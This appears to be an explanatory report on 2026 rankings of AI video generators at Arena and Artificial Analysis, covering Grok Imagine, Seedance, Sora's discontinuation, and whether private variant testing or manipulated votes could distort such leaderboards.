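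HappyHorse's lead was far larger than the ones before it. In June, Artificial Analysis gave it 1357 points in silent text-to-video, against 1273 for Seedance 2.0, 1250 for Kling 3.0 and 1233 for Grok Imagine. Its 124-point lead over Grok Imagine means viewers would choose HappyHorse's clip about two times in three. About 33 direct comparisons would be enough to tell a gap of that size from a tie, compared with about 464,000 for Grok Imagine's one-point lead over Veo 3.1 at Arena in February.

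With sound, HappyHorse lost its advantage over Seedance, and the two models tied at 1211 points in the June ranking, 112 ahead of third-placed Kling 3.0 Omni and 133 ahead of Grok Imagine. At Arena, whose voters can also hear the clips, Seedance led HappyHorse in text-to-video by 22 points on 12 May, with a margin of error of about 13. Seedance's soundtracks therefore probably made up for a weaker picture.

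Both models were also well ahead of the older ones at Arena. On 12 May, Seedance 2.0 led the best version of Veo 3.1 by 85 points and Sora 2 Pro by 89, so viewers would prefer its clips about 62% of the time. Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro were close together, and the two sites had ranked them in different orders, but both ranked Seedance and HappyHorse above all three.

### Arena and Grok Imagine Video 1.5

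Google led Arena's image-to-video ranking before xAI did. On 12 December 2025, two Google models were at the top, with 1402±16 and 1394±14 points. The best model from any other company, Alibaba's, had 1343±12. It was therefore unusual for Grok Imagine to draw level with Google in February.

Grok Imagine was still first on 6 March. Magic Hour also shows it first at Arena on 6 April, but its scores for Arena's leading models are identical to those of 6 March, so Magic Hour probably copied the older list. The exact date Grok Imagine lost first place is unknown.

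xAI released a successor, Grok Imagine Video 1.5, in May. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* lists it as an image-to-video model. It reportedly took first place in Arena's image-to-video ranking around 31 May, scoring 52 points more than version 1.0. With a gap of that size, viewers would choose the newer version's clip about 57% of the time.

Arena's changelog does not record the arrival of version 1.5, so neither the date nor the first-place ranking is certain. The size of the gain is plausible, because version 1.5 was still 43 points ahead of version 1.0 in December. The first-place ranking is harder to reconcile with later scores, since Seedance 2.0 was 26 points ahead of version 1.5 that month. Either Seedance had not yet joined the image-to-video ranking on 31 May, or the gap between the two changed considerably afterwards. In any case, the lead was brief, as the website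 Agentpedia described version 1.5 as third around the end of June.

Most of the improvement seems to have been in the sound. In August Artificial Analysis had both versions in its two image-to-video rankings:

| Ranking | Version 1.5 | Version 1.0 | Gain | Expected share for version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1328 | 1325 | 3 | 50.4% |
| With sound | 1111±8 | 1076±6 | 35 | 55.0% |

Viewers who saw only the picture could hardly tell the two versions apart. The 35-point gain with sound is well outside its margin of error of about 10 points and close to the 43-point gap at Arena.

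Version 1.0 held up well in silent image-to-video. In August, seven months after its release, it was still fifth, 40 points behind the new leader, Google's Gemini Omni Flash. With sound, it was eleventh, 115 points behind Seedance 2.0.

### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. It wanted to focus its staff and computing power on fewer products, and Sora used a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app had also become less popular, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept the research team but redirected it to simulating the physical world for robotics.

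The Sora team had proposed training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT. OpenAI instead decided to leave video generation because of the cost, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised an "epic" next release of Grok Imagine a day after OpenAI's announcement.

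*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora 2 Pro had dropped to 19th in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking, "well behind" models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. That fairly describes its rank, but the scores were closer than "well behind" suggests. In Magic Hour's April copy of the ranking, Sora 2 Pro was only 19 points behind Veo 3.1 and 78 behind first-placed Seedance 2.0, against which it would still win about 39% of votes. At Arena, Sora 2 Pro was still ahead of Grok Imagine in May.

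OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the last day for the API. Both voting sites therefore had about six more months to obtain new clips.

The shutdown affected the two sites differently. Arena makes its clips in response to users' prompts, so it can't collect new votes on Sora. The old votes still count, and Sora's score can move slightly as other models' results change. Artificial Analysis reuses prepared clips, but it can include Sora in its current text-to-video rankings only if it made clips from the new prompts before the API closed.

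Neither site seems to have tested Sora 2 against Grok Imagine in image-to-video, and neither can do so now. The only such comparison is from a third voting site, Design Arena. Magic Hour's April table lists Design Arena's image-to-video scores as 1328 for Grok Imagine, in first place, 1276 for Veo 3.1, and 1248 for both Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro. With an 80-point lead, Grok Imagine would be expected to win 61% of votes against either Sora model. Magic Hour gives no margins of error or vote counts for Design Arena, so it is unclear how reliable that figure is.

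### New leaders over the summer

Google took the lead again with Gemini Omni Flash, part of a new family of models. Google showed the model on 19 May, and Arena added it to its text-to-video ranking on 11 June. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, reports that the model led video generation with 1527 points. This must be Arena's text-to-video score, since the model's image-to-video score there was much lower. That score was 70 points higher than Seedance 2.0's in May.

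The results were less one-sided in Google's own tests. Human raters put Gemini Omni Flash first overall on 1,003 text prompts, but it tied for first with Grok Imagine and Kling on 355 pairs of pictures and prompts. The tie fits the August scores, in which Grok Imagine did best at animating pictures without sound.

Other models followed within weeks. Arena added MiniMax H3 on 3 August, Seedance 2.5 on 17 August and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in early September. Build Fast with AI's *Best AI Video Models 2026* put Wan 3.0 first in Artificial Analysis' ranking for text-to-video with sound, with 1242 points. Pinggy's *AI video generation* (2026) named Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 as the summer's new leaders. Neither source is strong, but both models were near the top of the leaderboard sites' own image-to-video rankings that autumn.

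### The latest standings

The next table shows Arena's image-to-video ranking of 1 December and the ranking for image-to-video with sound that Artificial Analysis published on 26 October. The two score columns use different scales.

| Model | Place at Arena | Score | Place at Artificial Analysis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1 | 1510 | not listed | |
| Kling 4.0 | 2 | 1498 | not listed | |
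| MiniMax H3 | 3 | 1495 | 1 | 1140±16 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 4 | 1495 | 3 | 1138±17 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 5 | 1488 | 4 | 1132±17 |
| Wan 3.0 | 6 | 1483 | 5 | 1127±16 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 7 | 1479 | 7 | 1121±18 |
| **Grok Imagine Video 1.5** | **11** | **1453** | **9** | **1067±17** |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 13 | 1443 | 12 | 1042±17 |
| **Grok Imagine 1.0** | **15** | **1410** | **not listed** | |
| Veo 3.1 | below 15 | | 13 | 1028±17 |
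| Veo 3.1 Fast | below 15 | | 15 | 1017±15 |

Grok Imagine 1.0 led Arena's ranking in February with 1402 points. In December it had 1410 points but was fifteenth, because newer models, including its own successor, had passed it. It would win about 36% of votes against the current leader. No version of Veo 3.1 is in Arena's top 15, so Grok Imagine 1.0 is still ahead of it, after leading it only narrowly in February.

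Only 19 points separate first place from seventh in the Artificial Analysis ranking, and given the margins of error, any of the top six models could be the best. Their prices differ much more than their scores. A minute of video costs $2.55 with FLUX 3 Max and $34.12 with Seedance 2.5, though both have 1138 points.

Version 1.5 was 73 points behind first place and would win about 40% of votes against MiniMax H3. Its lead over Veo 3.1 had grown from 27 points in August to 39. Version 1.5's listed price had risen from $8.40 to $15 a minute over the same period, so it no longer had the price advantage that version 1.0 started with.

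Version 1.0 still does well for its cost. Arena calculates its median cost as 56 cents per video, and no cheaper model with enough cost data scores higher. But Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash scores 100 points higher and costs only 14 cents more per video.

Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its image-to-video ranking with new prompts, as it had already done for text-to-video. Among models that anyone can download and run, MiniMax H3 leads both new rankings for video with sound. It has 1133±15 points in *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* and 1159±13 in *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. In text-to-video, viewers would choose its clip about 71% of the time over one from Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), which is fixed at 1000 points. In June, Kling 3.0 was 15 points ahead of Grok Imagine 1.0 in the older text-to-video ranking.

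## Whether private testing or manipulated votes could distort these rankings

A company can raise its place in a voting-based ranking without improving its model, either by testing several variants in private and publishing only the best score, or by arranging false votes. There is no public evidence that xAI did either with Grok Imagine 1.0. Arena tested the model before its release, but the score held steady as new votes came in afterwards. However, about a dozen changed votes could have reversed its one-point lead over Veo 3.1 in image-to-video.

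### Private testing of chatbots

The best-documented criticism of a voting site is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper about Arena's chatbot ranking, then called Chatbot Arena. Companies can have the site's visitors vote on an unreleased model under a code name. The paper found that some companies tested many variants this way and could then publish the score of one and withdraw the rest.

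"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted the unreleased models in comparisons sampled on Arena from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 in the months before it launched Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 in Arena's ranking of models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The startup Reka had one.

Visitors also saw some companies' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all comparisons on its busiest day, compared with up to 22% for one from xAI and 3.3% for one from Reka. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%.

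Companies can train models on this data. The researchers trained a model on mixtures containing up to 70% Arena data and reported a relative gain of up to 112% on Arena-Hard, an automatic test whose results closely follow Arena's.

Some of the researchers had a stake in the matter. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) lists Cohere Labs among their employers, and Cohere's models compete in Arena's rankings.

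### Picking the best of several equal variants

Suppose a company tests five variants that all have a true score of 1350. By chance, their measured scores might be 1337, 1345, 1350, 1355 and 1363. If the company releases the variant that scored 1363 and keeps its votes, its listed score is 13 points too high.

The gain grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of votes on each. Against evenly matched opponents, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. The table shows the average gain from picking the highest score among equally good variants.

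| Variants tested | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Votes cast after the release dilute this gain, because chance is as likely to lower the score in those votes as to raise it. A score that is 13 points too high after 1,000 votes will be only about 1 point too high after another 9,000.

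The researchers found larger gains in their simulation, but they report about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures conflict because testing more variants should never produce a smaller gain.

They also tried the method on the live site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on that gap is about 30 points, so chance easily explains it, but a company could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap probably reflects at least some difference in quality. When variants differ in quality, the one with the highest score tends to be a better model, so that part of the gain is legitimate.

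### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of the charges. It pointed out that the 100-point gain came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. That is close to the 14 points in the table above, so Arena appears to be right about the size of the effect for equally good variants. Still, 11 points is a lot in a ranking where the leaders are one or two points apart.

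Arena also denied favoring large companies. It replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as companies like xAI and OpenAI. That suggests xAI had tested only about three or four, though none of these models were video generators.

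Arena responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, did state in that policy that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena also promised to say explicitly in future that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the old wording was not clear enough.

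Arena did not deny that it showed some models more often, saying that visitors have a better experience when they see the best models and that the biggest companies often have several of these. It also objected that the 112% gain came from an automatic test with 500 prompts and an AI judge, which did not show that a model would gain as much with human voters. It has also argued that companies can't prepare for its prompts because about 70% are new each month. New prompts prevent a model from memorizing answers, but a company could still learn what kinds of requests and styles are popular with the site's users.

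### What Arena changed

Another dispute had broken out a few weeks before the paper appeared, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized to appeal to human voters. Arena responded that Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review and promised to add the downloadable version to the ranking.

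In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena said it planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the model's developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The broader "preliminary" tag, which Arena introduced on 18 September 2025, applies to any anonymously tested model, however many variants there were. Arena doesn't say how many new votes it takes to remove the tag.

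Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, openly allows companies to test multiple variants. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. A company that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 dispute.

Selective publication is still possible. Arena shares the results of an anonymous test only with the company, which can withdraw the model at any time. The public doesn't learn how many variants the company tested or how the others scored.

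### Grok Imagine's preliminary tag

Grok Imagine is tagged preliminary in both text-to-video and image-to-video in OpenEnvision Lab's copy of Arena's February rankings, so people had voted on it anonymously before its release. Arena already had 7,147 text-to-video votes on the model the day before launch, which also suggests earlier testing. The model gained about 640 votes a day over the next two weeks. At that rate, the early votes would have taken about 11 days to collect, so testing may have begun in mid-January.

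The tag does not show how many variants xAI tested. There is no public evidence that xAI tested other versions of the video model and withheld their scores. On the image-to-video leaderboard, Arena published scores for both the 720p version and the weaker 480p version.

The later scores are a partial check on whether xAI picked a variant with a lucky score, because such a score should have fallen as new votes diluted the old ones.

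| Date in 2026 | Text-to-video score | Votes | Share of votes cast after 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1357±12 | 7,147 | 0% |
| 6 March | 1358±9 | 33,739 | 79% |
| 12 May | 1357±7 | 108,058 | 93% |

The score did not fall between January and May. The margin of error on that change is about 10 points, so inflation larger than that would probably have been visible, but smaller inflation could have gone unnoticed. The 14-point drop between May and September came too late to be explained by such inflation, because nearly all the votes were already new by May.

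The 720p version's image-to-video score was also no lower in Arena's 1 December ranking than in February, although the voters and competitors had changed by then.

However, even slight selection could have decided first place in February, when Grok Imagine led Veo 3.1 by one point. With a margin of error of 9 points, picking the better of two equally good variants adds about 2.6 points on average. By September, Grok Imagine's lead was 17 points, too large for early luck to explain after more than half a million votes.

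The January result at Artificial Analysis is harder to check. The site also accepts models before their makers identify themselves, as it did with HappyHorse-1.0. Grok Imagine's silent text-to-video score was stable between April and June, but without the January score nobody can tell whether it fell in the first weeks.

### Uneven voting on video models

The complaint about uneven sampling applies to Arena's video rankings too. Between 27 January and 12 May, Grok Imagine took part in about 39% of the new text-to-video votes. If Arena had shown every model equally often, Grok Imagine's share would have been 5% to 7%. Sora 2 Pro took part in about 9% of the new votes, and the standard Veo 3.1 in less than 1%.

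The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed it to show new and leading models more often. That fits Grok Imagine's first weeks, but Arena doesn't explain why the model had such a large share for more than three months. Arena's reweighting is meant to keep uneven sampling from biasing the scores, but it can't make up for the missing votes on Veo 3.1.

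Frequent appearances may also have given xAI useful data. A company that runs its own model receives the prompts Arena sends to the model, so xAI presumably received many pictures and prompts from Arena's users. It could have used them to improve Grok Imagine Video 1.5, but there is no evidence that it did.

### How few votes can change first place

Several studies of chatbot rankings have found that a handful of votes can decide which model comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the leader of Chatbot Arena. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three votes in a set of 57,477, or removing five, was enough to put a different model first.

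These are worst cases, in which the researchers searched for the most influential votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved. It also took 13 times as many changes on average to put one model far enough ahead of another that their margins of error didn't overlap. The studies therefore give little reason to doubt large leads, but they show that a narrow first place can depend on very few votes.

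Changing about 13 of Veo 3.1 Audio 1080p's losses to wins would have erased Grok Imagine's one-point lead over it on 10 February. One point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points in a model's share of wins, and Veo had 8,979 votes. The 13 votes are about 0.003% of all the votes in the ranking. By contrast, bringing the best version of Veo 3.1 level with Seedance 2.0 in text-to-video in May would have taken more than a thousand reversed votes.

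How a site collects votes may also matter. Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on MT-Bench, a smaller collection of chatbot comparisons, were much harder to overturn, and they credited its expert judges and carefully written prompts. A later study by Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 92 of MT-Bench's 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader. Artificial Analysis' current method, with reviewed prompts and screened evaluators, is closer to MT-Bench's than Arena's is.

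### Deliberate manipulation

A dishonest voter usually can't choose which old votes to change, so they have to add new ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated this offline, to avoid contaminating the real ranking, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. It found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) names Artificial Analysis and LMArena as influential rankings that depend on user votes. In the paper's tests on about 100,000 chatbot votes from LMArena, manipulating under 2% of them moved many models up two or three places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, and Grok Imagine was in that position in Arena's text-to-video ranking.

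They also found that people can distort rankings while voting honestly, by submitting the kind of prompts that suit one model. This alone raised some models by up to 15 places. Arena is more exposed to this than Artificial Analysis because its users write their own prompts.

A third method is to enter extra models that change the others' scores. This seems less of a concern in these video rankings, because the scores of Grok Imagine and Sora 2 Pro hardly changed when two much stronger models joined Arena's list.

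Hiding the models' names only partly protects against manipulated votes. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) found that image generators have such distinctive styles that outsiders can often identify them, even without control over the prompt. Video generators probably have recognizable styles too, and their clips may also differ in length, resolution and sound. Someone who recognizes a model can vote for or against it regardless of quality, and a company's fans and critics could do this without coordinating.

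### Safeguards at the two sites

Arena limits each person to two pairs of clips a day, which makes false voting slow. Casting 2% of the image-to-video votes Arena had in February would have taken 100 people about 40 days. But a few dozen extra votes could overturn a one-point lead, and the limit would not prevent that. Arena also filters out odd voting patterns and duplicates, and checks for responses that give away a model's identity. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which Arena's founders helped write, estimates how many false votes an attacker would need.

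Fleisig and colleagues recommend requiring voters to log in and checking for people whose votes consistently help one model. They warn that manipulation remains hard to detect if a group splits the manipulated votes among its members or if those members vote honestly most of the time.

Artificial Analysis avoids most of these problems by counting only screened evaluators' votes, but the public has to trust the company's choice of evaluators and prompts. Arena is easier for outsiders to check because it has published its ranking code and releases part of its data.

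There is no public evidence that anyone manipulated votes on Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 or Sora 2 at either site.

### Commercial ties

Arena, also known as LMArena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company that has announced $100 million in seed funding. According to its FAQ, it sells evaluations to businesses, software developers and AI model companies. Some of its customers may therefore also compete in its public rankings. It is unclear whether xAI, Google or OpenAI was paying for evaluations when Grok Imagine entered.

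This gives Arena a reason to keep AI companies happy, and private testing is one of the services they value. But its evaluations would be worth little if people thought companies could buy their rankings. Arena says it treats all models the same and lets the community's votes decide the result. That does not fully settle concerns about its independence, because Arena still decides how often to show each model, which votes to filter out and when to retire a model.

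Less is known about who funds Artificial Analysis. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* disclosed that Andrew Ng has a stake in the company, which gives him an interest in the site's reputation but no obvious reason to prefer xAI's model to Google's or OpenAI's. The company's policy of taking no money for listings or favorable results addresses the most direct conflict of interest, but outsiders can't tell from the published scores whether it follows that policy.
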